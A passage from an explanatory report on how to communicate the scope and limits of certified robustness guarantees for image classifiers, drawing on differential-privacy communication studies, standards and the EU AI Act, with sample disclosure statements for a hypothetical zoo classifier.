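| Companies like Apple and Uber use it | 1.86 | – | 1.99 | – | – |
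| People incur "almost no risk" | 2.58 | 1.86 | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.27 |
| Technical explanation | – | – | 2.30 | 1.70 | 1.90 |

Neither the "gold standard" description nor the one naming Apple and Uber explains what the method protects against, but each nearly doubled the odds that people expected protection from hackers. That expectation is correct for a typical local system but not for a typical central one. For a central system, 13 of the 18 increases in the table are misleading, because only the expectations about published charts are correct.

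Cummings and colleagues made 36 comparisons, including six about leaks to the organisation collecting the data, where no description made a clear difference. They did not adjust for the number of comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about two results this strong, far fewer than the 18 they found.

Some readers would therefore probably take "certified robust" to cover attacks that the certificate leaves out. The effect may not be the same size, because most people have heard of stolen data but few have heard of adversarial examples, so their expectations may be weaker or different. The survey also underrepresented older and less educated Americans.

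Readers can also underestimate a guarantee. When Smart and colleagues described a local system to survey participants, a surprisingly large number did not realise that it protected them from more than hackers. People may replace an unfamiliar threat with one they already know.

Even trained practitioners sometimes confuse attacks on a model with ordinary computer security. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, most of whom had studied machine learning and held a PhD. The interviewers asked them to draw their system and mark where someone could attack it. One participant started with altered inputs but moved on to which keys the company used. Another thought that poisoning the training data would require getting through Google's cloud infrastructure, although an attacker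 may be able to do it by uploading data as an ordinary user. A third took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software package.

Many participants also described a whole workflow, sometimes with several models, rather than the single model that researchers usually study. A buyer who thinks this way may take "certified" to describe the whole product. Nine of the 15 believed they were already using techniques that worked as defences, though Bieringer and colleagues did not check whether these were effective.

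Mink and colleagues recruited their 21 participants through a freelancing website. Nearly half didn't know about attacks on machine learning, and some confused the subject with generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing artificial data. Three had studied these attacks at university, and each of them could name at least one threat, but none of the three could describe a specific defence for the data or the model.

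Neither interview study asked about certificates, and the samples are too small to show how common these confusions are. But if people who build such systems have trouble telling the threats apart, a non-specialist such as a zoo manager is unlikely to work out a certificate's limits without help.

### "Officially approved"

None of these studies tested whether people mistake a mathematical certificate for official approval. The main reason to expect this mistake is the ordinary meaning of "certified".

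Research on privacy policies gives some indirect support. Smart and colleagues cite a finding that people sometimes assume a website does not share their data with third parties just because it has a privacy policy. A certificate could likewise reassure people who don't know what it guarantees, especially since the word "certificate" already suggests approval.

Business customers may have another reason to make this mistake. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants took security courses, such as CompTIA Security+, because clients or government agencies required them. A customer used to asking for such qualifications might mistake a robustness certificate for one. Mink and colleagues knew of no commercial course or certification that covered attacks on machine learning, so in 2023 a customer could not have asked for a qualification in that subject.

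*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which examines labelling practices, cites an empirical study of certification labels for AI products by Scharowski and colleagues (2023) and another study of how certifications affect the perceived trustworthiness of AI systems. Such research can help predict whether a label would reassure the zoo manager. But a label could increase the manager's trust without helping the manager understand who issued it or what it covers.

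### "99.9% safe"

The error rate of 0.001 limits only the chance of a false certificate. The manager might subtract it from 1 and conclude that the classifier is 99.9% safe, which could wrongly be taken to mean that 999 in 1,000 attacks fail or that 999 in 1,000 answers are right.

None of these studies tested this misreading, but research on other probabilities makes it plausible. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart et al., 2023) cites findings from health and computational science that people struggle to reason about probabilistic risks.

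Weather forecasts cause a similar confusion. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) found that people disagree about what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" refers to. Some think it will rain for 30% of the day, or over 30% of the area. It is intended to mean that it rains on about 30% of the days with such a forecast. The brochure's "error rate 0.001" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what the 0.001 is a share of.

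Research on how people interpret confidence intervals applies more directly, because smoothing certificates are based on a confidence bound. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated uses. It is easy to mistake the 95% for the probability that one particular interval is correct. Hoekstra and colleagues (2014) found that researchers, as well as students, often misread such intervals. The manager's advisers may therefore misread the 0.001 even if they have technical training.

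A certificate could be even harder to interpret than a weather forecast. People can check a forecast against the weather every day, but a customer will rarely find out whether a certificate was true.

### "Always right"

Of these beliefs, we have the least evidence that non-specialists think a certified answer must be correct. The privacy studies help little here, because differential privacy does not promise correct answers.

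The best reason to expect this misreading is the way specialists describe certification. Cullen and colleagues note that papers usually describe the certified radius as reaching towards the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the model's original answer is right. Even their own 2024 paper opens by describing certification as guaranteeing the absence of adversarial examples near an input, although it later explains that adversarial examples can themselves receive certificates.

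A reader who learns that there are no adversarial examples nearby could easily conclude that nobody has fooled the system and that its answer is correct. But none of these studies measured how many lay readers would draw those conclusions.

### Would people drop other safeguards?

Smart and colleagues came closest to testing whether a misleading guarantee changes what people do. They asked 308 adults, chosen to roughly represent the US population, to share which of 200 websites they had visited in the past year. Before sending the answers, software would randomly change about 2, 50 or 98 of the 200, depending on the group, so the protection ranged from almost none to strong.

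Participants read one of three explanations. The first, from Uber, praised differential privacy but left out how strong the protection was. The second, adapted from Apple, gave a value for ε with little help in interpreting it. The third, written by the researchers, specified how many answers would change. People who agreed to share their browsing data saw a progress bar and had reason to think the upload was real, although the researchers collected none.

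If vague assurances mislead people into taking risks, Uber's text should have persuaded more people to share when the protection was weak. But the explanations had little effect. Most participants had already decided whether to share, and fewer than a quarter changed their minds after reading about the protection. Many gave other reasons for their choice, such as trusting or distrusting the researchers, or having nothing to hide. With nine combinations of text and protection, each group had only about 34 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

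Cummings and colleagues also found that none of their six descriptions made people clearly more willing to share data. Xiong and colleagues (2020) had earlier found an increase, but they used longer descriptions and excluded people who twice failed questions about the descriptions.

Cummings and colleagues suggest that their descriptions often raised expectations about leaks that the respondent wasn't worried about. In a separate survey of 1,216 people, they asked which leaks concerned each respondent, then stated how likely those leaks were. Among people concerned about hackers, those who read that there was no such risk had about three times the odds of agreeing to share as those who read that the risk was higher than that of a bank account break-in. An assurance can therefore affect a decision when it addresses the person's own concern, as "certified robust against attacks" might for a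 manager worried about attacks.

The people in these studies decide whether to share their own data, whereas Cullen and colleagues are concerned with organisations deciding which protections to maintain. Safeguards cost money, so a company has a reason to believe it can do without one. In interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, seven of the 15 participants doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack their systems, and four regarded such attacks as someone else's responsibility. A certificate could give practitioners like these another reason not to act. But a company may also have security staff, contracts and audits that stop one person's misunderstanding from deciding the matter.

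Most of the participants in Mink and colleagues' study had no defences against attacks on machine learning, so a certificate could not lead them to drop any. The greater risk for companies like theirs may be that someone thinks the certificate also covers break-ins and neglects ordinary security, such as passwords and access controls.

Suppliers can't rely on customers to notice such mistakes. Participants in Smart and colleagues' surveys felt they had understood the explanations well, but did poorly on questions about them. Even if the zoo manager says the brochure is clear, the supplier still has to ask what the manager thinks it promises.

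## Which ways of explaining a guarantee have been tested?

The closest tests come from differential privacy. Several teams have written competing explanations of a privacy guarantee, shown each to a different group and compared the results. They measured up to three outcomes: whether people understood the guarantee, whether they trusted it, and what they decided to do. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others.

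### Describing the mechanism or its consequences

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, asked online workers in the United States to imagine that a health app wanted their personal information. Some descriptions of differential privacy explained the mechanism, such as the random noise that hides each person's data. Others stated a consequence, namely whether people's privacy depends on the company being trustworthy. Privacy depends on the company in the central form of differential privacy, but not in the local form, where each phone adds noise before sending any data.

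The local form gives stronger protection, so groups that understood it should have shared more under it. But groups that read definitions were willing to let the app's server use 49.7% of their answers under the local form, compared with 54.0% under the central one. Company names in the descriptions explain part of this difference, because it disappeared when the researchers removed them. Groups that read about the consequences shared 58.7% under the local form and 52.6% under the central one.

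Saying more about the mechanism could also mislead people. When the description emphasised that noise is added before the data leave the phone, participants more often chose to keep sensitive answers on the phone. Xiong and colleagues suspect that participants thought the protection applied only on the phone.

In the last experiment, 540 people each read a description and answered five questions about what it implied. Some read a new kind of description, which traced who receives the data at each step, mentioned the loss of accuracy and left out technical terms. The table gives the share of correct answers, first for the central form and then for the local form.

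| Question about | Definition | Consequence | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy from attackers | 19% / 26% | 87% / 77% | 51% / 78% |
| Privacy from the company's employees | 28% / 27% | 41% / 40% | 48% / 76% |
| Privacy from other companies | 52% / 32% | 52% / 51% | 59% / 76% |
| Loss of accuracy | 27% / 22% | 14% / 20% | 49% / 55% |
| Usefulness of the data to other companies | 56% / 60% | 81% / 57% | 90% / 84% |

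Stating the consequence greatly improved people's answers about attackers, which the text addressed directly, but not their answers about the loss of accuracy, which it left out. People mostly learned what the text told them and could not work out the rest. They could reread the description while answering, so these scores do not measure what they would remember a week later.

A replication by Kühtreiber and colleagues confirmed that participants did not fully understand differential privacy from such descriptions (cited in Franzen, Müller-Birn and Wegwarth, 2024, *Communicating the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*).

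### Percentages, counts and icons

Xiong and colleagues' descriptions left out ε, the number that determines how strong the protection is. Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues (*Am I Private and If so, How Many?*, 2022) converted ε into the risk that sensitive information would leak, and presented it in formats from medicine, such as "52%" or "26 out of 50". Their 343 participants understood these formats about as well as the usual descriptions in words, but felt less confident in their understanding. People with weak number skills were overconfident with several of the number formats and with the usual description. Overconfident people are less likely to look for the information they lack.

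Nanayakkara and colleagues tested three ways of conveying ε on 963 adults in the United States. Participants imagined that their employer had asked whether they felt supported by their manager, and that they wanted to answer "no" but the manager might retaliate. The company would add noise to the total number of "no" answers, and the manager would see only the result.

One group read that, for ε = 0.5, the manager would believe the employee had answered "no" in 39 of 100 potential reports if the employee stayed out of the survey, and in 61 of 100 if the employee took part. A second group saw the same counts with a grid of 100 icons. A third saw five sample reports for each choice, with no summary of the odds.

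The counts come from a short calculation. The manager knows that everyone else answered "yes", so the true total is 0 or 1, and a reported total above 0.5 points to a "no". If the employee stays out, noise alone pushes the total above 0.5 with probability

½ × e^(−ε/2),

which is 0.39 for ε = 0.5. If the employee takes part, the probability is 1 minus this, or 0.61. For ε = 4, which is much weaker protection, the counts are 7 and 93.

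The researchers measured understanding by asking people whether taking part made the manager more likely to suspect a "no", and whether it more than doubled that likelihood. The table gives odds ratios, where a number above 1 means the format increased the odds of the outcome relative to the comparison group.

| Format | Correct answers, compared with sample reports | Feeling of having enough information, compared with a description without ε | Willingness to share, compared with a description without ε |
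|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in text | 4.68 | 1.76 | over 2 |
| Counts with icons | 7.56 | 1.66 | nearly 2 |
| Five sample reports | 1 (reference) | no clear difference | nearly 4 |

The icons even led to more correct answers than a version of the story with no privacy protection, which involved no probabilities at all.

The questions were easier to answer from the counts, however, because those readers could compare 61 with 39, while readers of the sample reports had to infer the odds from a few random numbers. For ε = 0.1, the noise has an average size of 10, but the employee's answer changes the total by only 1, so readers can learn almost nothing about the odds from five reports. The result supports stating a comparison outright instead of leaving readers to infer it. It does not show that counts work better than percentages, because no group read percentages.

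The case for using counts instead of percentages comes mainly from research on health risks, which Nanayakkara and colleagues summarise. People often reason better about "10 out of 100" than about "10%". But they may judge 1 out of 10 to be less likely than 10 out of 100 because the numbers are smaller, so a writer should use the same total throughout. Icons can particularly help people with weak number skills.

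Natural frequencies are counts that start from one group of cases and divide it step by step, so the reader can see what each number is a share of. In natural frequencies, the result of the earlier ImageNet test of smoothing at radius 0.14 is that about 701 of every 1,000 photographs received a certificate, and about 140 of those 701 had a wrong answer. In percentages, a developer could say that 14% of photographs were certified with a wrong answer, or that 20% of certificates were for wrong answers. Both are true, but they seem to conflict unless the reader notices that the first is a share of all photographs and the second a share of the certified ones.

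In five experiments with 5,780 people, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that stating the uncertainty around numbers reduced trust in the numbers and their source only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of figures (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*). This is relevant to suppliers who might worry that stating an error rate will put customers off. However, the experiments covered facts such as migration figures, so the result may not extend to a list of attacks that a product does not resist.

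### Metaphors, illustrations and interactive displays

A metaphor can make a mechanism familiar, but it also brings associations the writer did not intend. Bullek and colleagues (2017) explained local differential privacy with a wheel of fortune, where the spin determined whether people answered truthfully or gave a particular answer. Participants could correctly rank three wheels by how well they protected privacy. When choosing one for a sensitive question, 75% took the most protective wheel, but 20% took the least protective. Those 20% mostly wanted to answer truthfully, and giving an answer assigned by the wheel felt like lying.

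Karegar and colleagues (2022) compared the noise to blurring a photograph. Nanayakkara and colleagues say that such metaphors can convey that more noise gives more privacy and less accuracy, but not what a particular ε means. For smoothing, the blurred photograph could be especially confusing because the system actually adds noise to pictures, so the zoo manager might conclude that the certificate covers blurry photographs.

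For *Using Illustrations to Communicate Differential Privacy Trust Models* (2022), Xiong, Wu and colleagues drew diagrams of three forms of differential privacy and tested them in two online experiments with 595 people. Later papers disagree about how well such illustrations work. *We Need a Standard* (2025) says that illustrations and animations significantly improve understanding, but Franzen and colleagues (2024) report that understanding remained poor and that animations did no better than still pictures.

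The 2024 study by Franzen and colleagues tested whether people's choice to donate data matched their own privacy concerns, which is a stricter test of a good decision. Among the 378 participants, choices matched concerns best when people had both a picture of the risk and controls for exploring it. Telling people about the risk did not change how many donated. An explanation can therefore improve decisions in a way the donation rate doesn't measure, because people who switch to donating can offset those who switch to refusing.

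### Showing attacks to learners

*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) presents ADVEx, an interactive website that teaches how attacks fool image classifiers. Learners move a slider to make the attack's changes larger, and see the altered picture, the classifier's scores and its accuracy on a whole test set. They can also compare an ordinary classifier side by side with one trained to resist attacks.

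The researchers tested the ADVEx tool on 12 people who knew some machine learning but little about adversarial attacks, and excluded the scores of two who did badly on basic questions. The other ten answered 50% of the questions about attacks correctly beforehand and 93% after using the tool for an average of 16 minutes. All 12 said they had learned about attacks, and seven experts who tried ADVEx also liked it.

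The gain is large, but the study had no comparison group. You et al. argue that existing tools were too limited for a fair comparison and that ADVEx should supplement ordinary teaching, not replace it. Still, the study cannot separate the effect of the interactive display from that of the written explanations that came with it, and a few pages of text might have worked as well. Participants also knew that a second quiz was coming, with a prize for the best scores, and five of its questions on attacks had appeared in the first.

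The ADVEx evaluation included no questions about certificates. ADVEx shows a classifier's accuracy against one chosen attack at a time, which measures empirical robustness. A beginner who sees a classifier withstand one attack of a given size might think no attack of that size can succeed.

The choice of pictures matters too. You et al. criticise an older tool that demonstrates attacks on black-and-white digits, where the changes are easy to see. They warn that the tool could make learners overconfident about spotting altered pictures.

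### When trust rises without understanding

In one of Xiong and colleagues' experiments, 133 people agreed to share sensitive health information after reading about the protection. Of these, 82 gave the protection as a reason, but only 28 wrote something that showed some understanding of it. Others may have understood more than they wrote, though one simply found that it sounded "viable and trustworthy".

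In an earlier experiment in the series, about 65% of those who read a definition of central differential privacy expressed trust, compared with 51% of those who read only about the app's benefits. Yet when Xiong and colleagues later tested a nearly identical definition without the company names, only 19% to 56% of readers answered each question correctly. The later experiments found no clear differences in trust, so the company names may have produced some of the earlier difference.

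Finding a text clear is also a poor sign of understanding it. None of the 22 people who read a description of the central form's consequences rated it as hard to understand. In a different group that answered questions about the same description, 59% did not give the right answer about the company's employees.

Of the three formats, Nanayakkara and colleagues' sample reports produced the fewest correct answers and the greatest willingness to share. Across the formats, people became less willing to share as ε rose, so they were taking the strength of the protection into account. But an organisation that judged its explanation by how many people agreed to share would have chosen the format people understood least.

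Praising a method can have a similar effect. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) argues that calling differential privacy a "gold standard" inspires confidence without telling people what it guarantees. This is expert opinion, but it fits the survey described earlier, in which the phrase nearly doubled the odds that people expected protection from hackers.

The way a privacy risk is presented can change people's decisions even after they have learned the basics. In *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023), participants read a tutorial, passed a quiz and then chose a value of the privacy parameter ε after seeing how much risk it posed to the people in a dataset. Changing how the researchers presented those risks changed the values participants chose.

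### What carries over to a certificate

Both guarantees limit what an attacker can achieve under stated assumptions. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes the worst case for privacy as an adversary who knows everything about everyone in the data except whether one person is present. With high probability, the published result can change the adversary's belief about that person by at most a fixed amount. A certificate similarly accounts for the most damaging change within the radius.

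The finding most likely to carry over is that readers need to be told the consequences. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2023) draw the same lesson from their research in *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects*. If the zoo manager needs to know that the certificate doesn't cover stickers, the supplier should say so, because the manager won't work that out from a definition of the ℓ2 norm.

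Explanations that use counts transfer less well from privacy guarantees to certified robustness. The privacy parameter limits how much a random report helps someone guess, so "61 out of 100 reports" can describe it truthfully. A certified radius can't be expressed as a count in this way, so "999 out of 1,000 attacks fail" would be false. Counts suit only the parts of the guarantee that are proportions, such as the 0.001 chance of a false certificate or the share of test photographs that were certified and correct.

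Giving the manager a useful comparison is also harder. The employee could compare taking part with staying out, but the manager would want to compare a certified photograph with an uncertified one, and nobody knows how likely an attack on the uncertified one is to succeed.

The one advantage of a radius is that a supplier can illustrate it. A picture of the panda before and after a permitted change conveys the size of the change far better than "ℓ2 radius 1.0" does. But a few altered pictures are only examples, like the sample reports, and could give the manager the same false reassurance. No set of examples can show that the guarantee covers *every* change of that size. The manager may also assume that it covers any change that looks equally small, but altering every brightness value by 4 levels is hard to see and is six times larger than the guarantee allows.

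A slider like the one in ADVEx could show a range of attack sizes, with a mark at the certified radius. The manager might think that attacks start to succeed at the mark, when it only shows where the guarantee ends. The display would have to label the area beyond the mark "unknown" rather than "unsafe".

The results about decisions apply least well to the zoo manager, because the manager is choosing safeguards rather than deciding whether to share personal data, and a mistake may harm other people.

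### An experiment on certificates

A direct test could recruit people who approve software purchases at work but have no training in machine learning. Each would play the zoo manager and read one of five explanations of the panda certificate:

1. the brochure's line, "certified robust against attacks, error rate 0.001";
2. an account of the vote over noisy copies;
3. a plain statement of what the certificate covers and leaves out;
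4. the same statement with pictures of changes inside and outside the radius;
5. the same statement with the error rate and test results as counts.

Comparing the third explanation, the plain statement, with each of the other four would show whether it improves on the brochure or the account of the mechanism, and what pictures and counts each add. Allowing for four comparisons, the researchers would need about 240 people per group, or 1,200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 65% correct answers.

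To measure understanding, the researchers could describe situations to participants and ask whether the guarantee covers each one. In one, an attacker makes a change smaller than the radius. In others, someone puts a sticker on the enclosure, or the classifier had already mistaken a wombat for a panda before anyone altered the photograph. The guarantee must cover some of the situations, so that a participant who distrusts everything does not get a perfect score. Some should also be missing from the explanation, to test whether people can apply it to new cases. The researchers could also ask what the 0.001 refers to.

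Participants would separately rate their trust in the classifier, before and after reading, and how well they thought they had understood what they read. Researchers could then compare both ratings with the participants' answers.

For the decision, each participant could receive a small budget and choose when to pay for a human check. A check might cost 5 pence and an undetected wrong answer 50 pence, and participants would keep what is left. They would lose money on attacks the certificate does not cover if they trust it too much, and on unnecessary checks if they trust it too little. The researchers could also give half of each group a radius of 1.0 and the other half 0.1, then describe an attacker who makes changes of size 0.5. People who understand the radius should pay for more checks when it is 0.1. Comparing how strongly each explanation produces this difference would take a larger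 sample.

The researchers should also measure participants' number skills, which affected the results in the privacy studies, and repeat some questions a week later without the text. If the pictures increased participants' trust and led them to check less without improving their answers, that would be a reason to leave the pictures out of a brochure, even if customers liked them.

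## What should a plain statement of the guarantee say?

To state a certificate's scope plainly, a supplier can borrow from rules and examples written for related purposes. The most useful are a European law, two documents from standards bodies, and a software project's public account of its own proofs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems to give written instructions to deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier has tested and the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might affect those levels. They must also cover human oversight, the hardware the system needs,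 and maintenance, including software updates.

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets the standard that the system itself must meet. Its wording before this year's amendments requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, among the attacks that suppliers must address "where appropriate", while its paragraph on robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a supplier reports a "robustness certificate" under robustness, the deployer could therefore think that it covers a faulty camera.

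Under the EU AI Act, suppliers must declare their accuracy levels and the metrics behind them, but Article 15 names no metric for robustness. One supplier might report 60% accuracy against a single attack program, and another 37% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0. Both could call their figure a level of robustness, although only the second comes with a guarantee. AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define any of these three terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

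Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk under the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason given in the regulation for changing the rules is the delay in preparing technical standards. The opening requirement of Article 15 stays the same, as the Future of Life Institute's updated copy, *Article 15*, shows.

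An animal classifier in a zoo is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the panda system's supplier probably has no duty under either article, but the zoo can still ask for the same information.

### What the standards bodies add

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), covers the use of formal methods to assess neural networks. It describes a "stability criterion" for judging whether a network's output stays the same over a set of inputs. Anyone who sets one must define at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the property they expect to hold.

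Under the standard, an attempted proof can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A comparison of two networks is accurate only if they perform the same task and the criterion covers the same inputs and proves the same thing for both.

ISO/IEC wrote the standard for developers. A formula that the zoo manager cannot read would meet its three minimum requirements. The requirements also do not include an error rate or the version of the network.

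NIST AI 100-2 (2025), the US standards institute's survey of attacks and defences, notes that smoothing usually certifies only some test samples, and that formal verification takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale. It also finds results from different papers "routinely incomparable" because their assumptions and methods differ. A certified share therefore means little without the name of the test and the size of the permitted change. The report deliberately leaves open how organisations should decide whether to use AI given these attacks and defences, and sets no rules for what a supplier should disclose.

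Its examples of real attacks help in choosing which exclusions to mention first. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, rather than calculating the best change to each pixel. ID.me, a face-recognition service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, including masks, deepfakes and images of other people. An ordinary ℓ2 certificate would help little against most of these methods.

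Many developers already publish a model card, a short document that lists a model's version, intended uses, test results and known limitations. A certificate's scope would fit there, but general headings such as "limitations" do not prompt the developer to name the norm or explain the error rate.

### How a software project explains its proofs

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Its developers have proved that its code does what their specification requires, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what those proofs take for granted. They wrote it for readers with a technical background but no expertise in formal verification.

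The entries are specific. The proofs assume, for example, that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, and they leave out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Some entries also include instructions for users. For example, users must separately verify the drivers for certain devices that can write to memory directly. In the entry on virtual memory, the developers admit that human error is possible and that readers "have to trust us". They argue that the list makes the system easier to trust, because a user can examine a few small parts instead of many thousands of lines.

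The seL4 project also warns users that its proofs don't cover every configuration. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick writes that downloading seL4 does not mean having a verified kernel, and that users need to know which proofs hold for their configuration. An older forum post, *Which code is verified?*, explains that the proof covers the code for one combination of settings.

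A supplier of a certified classifier could copy much of this, but has to add two figures that seL4's developers don't need: the share of photographs that receive a certificate, and the chance that a certificate is false. The seL4 proofs describe how the kernel behaves in general, whereas a smoothing certificate covers one photograph and has a small chance of being false.

The seL4 developers also insist that assumptions are not limitations. A statement of what a certificate guarantees should list the two separately. An auditor can check the assumption that the system uses fresh noise for every photograph, but checking cannot remove a limitation such as the lack of protection against stickers.

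### What to include

Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to present certificates as "constrained assurances" tied to particular threat models, sizes of change and data, so that nobody mistakes them for "blanket protections". The following list is a proposal for doing this, based on the documents above and on research into privacy explanations. Nobody has tested the list or the sample statements below on readers.

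1. What stays the same. The statement has to separate an unchanged answer from a correct one.
2. Under which changes. An auditor needs the norm, while other readers need to know what kind of editing it describes.
3. How large those changes are. The supplier should translate the radius into a change to a picture.
4. For what share of inputs. The figure needs the name of the test set, and preferably a second figure from the buyer's own pictures. Article 13 asks for the level a deployer can expect, which a public benchmark may not predict.
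5. With what error rate. The statement must specify what the rate is a share of.
6. What the guarantee does not cover. The list should start with the attacks that people are most likely to try.
7. Which version the supplier checked. This includes any compression, since NIST warns that models stored with fewer bits inherit the original's vulnerabilities and add new ones.
8. What to do when there is no certificate. An inconclusive result is common, so users need an instruction for it.

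A supplier should write the most detailed version of the statement first and shorten it for other readers. Otherwise, someone may write a brochure without knowing what the certificate covers.

### The full version, for an auditor

The table fills in the list for the panda system and adds a row for assumptions. The version number is invented, but the test results are the ones Cohen and colleagues reported for a noise level of 0.5.

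| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What stays the same | The class that wins the vote over noisy copies. This does not include its share of the vote, the answer of the base classifier used alone, or whether the class is correct. |
| Permitted changes | Any change of ℓ2 size up to 1.0 to the 224 by 224 pixel picture, with values from 0 to 1, after resizing and before any other processing. |
| Size of those changes | One colour value altered by 255 levels, or about 65,000 of the 150,528 values altered by 1 level. Altering every value by 1 level exceeds the limit. |
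| Share of inputs | Of 500 ImageNet photographs, about 57% classified correctly, and about 37% both classified correctly and certified (margin of error about 4 percentage points). Certified ratio, and all figures for the buyer's photographs: to be measured. |
| Error rate | For each attempt to certify a photograph, a chance of at most 0.001 that the procedure issues a false certificate. |
| Assumptions to check | The system draws fresh noise for each attempt, and an attacker cannot predict it. Every answer comes from the vote. Rounding does not noticeably alter the noise or the radius. |
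| Not covered | Cropping, blurring, masks, stickers, rotation and lighting changes that exceed the limit; poisoned training data; copying of the model; break-ins; wrong answers on unaltered photographs. |
| Version | Version 2.3, with digital fingerprints of the weights and preprocessing code; noise level 0.5; 100 copies to choose the class and 100,000 to certify it; software library, processor and number format. |
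| No certificate | The system withholds its answer and sends the photograph to a member of staff. The operator records how often this happens. |

The certified ratio needs its own entry because the 37% leaves out certificates for wrong answers.

A misleading version would be:

> Certified accuracy: 37% at radius 1.0.

The sentence omits the radius's unit, since it doesn't specify the norm or where in the processing the supplier measured the radius. If the supplier measured it after preprocessing, the limit on changes to the original picture may be much smaller. An auditor might not think to ask about these details because the sentence looks technical.

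### A paragraph for the buyer

The zoo manager has to decide whether to buy the system and which other protections to keep. The paragraph for the manager therefore puts more weight on exclusions and practical consequences:

> This guarantee covers only attacks that make very small changes to the pixels of a photograph. When the system certifies a photograph, no pixel change within a fixed limit will alter the animal it names, but that name may have been wrong to begin with. The limit would let an attacker turn one colour value in one pixel from darkest to brightest, but not brighten the whole photograph by a single step. In a test on 500 photographs from a public collection, the system named the right animal and certified the photograph in about 37 of every 100 cases. Your photographs may give a different result, and we can test a sample if you ask. On average, at most 1 in every 1,000 attempts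 to certify a photograph produces a false certificate. The guarantee does not cover cropping, blurring, masks, stickers, rotated photographs, tampering with the training data or break-ins to your computers, so you will still need your other protections. It applies only to version 2.3, and no official body has approved it. Certifying a photograph takes about two minutes. If a photograph has no certificate, a member of staff should identify the animal.

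The sentence about official approval is there because "certified" ordinarily suggests such approval. The two minutes matter because a manager who expects a gate to open at once could not use a system with that delay. Cullen and colleagues complain that research papers rarely give users enough detail about computing demands to judge whether a method suits them.

Compare the paragraph with this line:

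> Certified 99.9% secure against adversarial attacks.

This presents the certifying procedure's error rate as a measure of how often the defence succeeds. It also omits the limit on the size of the change, so "attacks" appears to include all the attacks listed as exclusions.

### Two sentences for the person using it

Staff at the gate see a photograph, the name of an animal and, if the system has certified the answer, a tick. This version of the product also shows answers without a tick.

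> A tick means there is strong evidence that changing this photo's pixels by less than a very small limit would not change the answer. The answer may still be wrong. If there is no tick, or if a mistake could be dangerous, ask a keeper to identify the animal.

"Strong evidence" replaces the error rate because the person at the gate doesn't need the exact number. The sentence refers to a limit rather than to "changes too small to see" because some invisible changes are larger than the certified radius. The statement omits the list of exclusions. Someone at a gate can't tell whether an attacker has blurred a photograph or poisoned the training data, so the second sentence gives an instruction that also helps in those cases.

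The operator should show the tick only to staff where possible, because certificates can help an attacker.

A designer might be tempted to write this on the screen:

> Verified: panda.

The label wrongly seems to confirm that the animal is a panda, so the person at the gate may not look through the fence, where they would have seen the mistake.

### If nobody reads the caveats

A busy manager may read the first sentence of the buyer's paragraph and skip the rest. The privacy experiments do not show how often this would happen, because the researchers recruited people to read the descriptions and answer questions about them, which gave those people a reason to pay attention that a customer with a brochure does not have.

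The supplier can allow for this by putting the main limit in the same sentence as the claim. The buyer's paragraph opens with "one kind of attack", so even a reader who stops there learns that the protection is partial. The same reader would miss the limit if the paragraph opened with "robust against attacks" and left the limit to a footnote.

A supplier can build some caveats into the product. If the system withholds its answer whenever certification fails, the person at the gate does not have to remember what a missing tick means. This works only for conditions the system can detect. It can't recognise every photograph with a sticker in it, so the supplier has to explain the sticker caveat to the manager.

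Before the sale, the supplier could also ask the manager a few questions from the proposed experiment and explain again whatever the manager gets wrong.

The objection still has some force, because an unread list of exclusions may protect the supplier in a dispute more than it protects the zoo. But leaving the list out would also keep it from the auditor, whose job includes reading it and who can warn the manager.

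### If plain words lose the precision

The guarantee depends on an exact norm, radius and procedure, and "a very small limit" specifies none of them. A critic could say that a plain statement is therefore different from the one the mathematics supports.

Simplification can mislead, even in a careful project. The seL4 home page promotes proofs of properties including the "absence of information leakage". The summary beside it lists five kinds of assumption: assembly code, boot code, machine interface, hardware and DMA (direct access to memory by devices). It omits side channels, which are indirect ways for information to escape, such as the time a calculation takes. According to the full list, the confidentiality proof does not cover timing. A reader who saw only the summary could think that the proofs rule out every leak.

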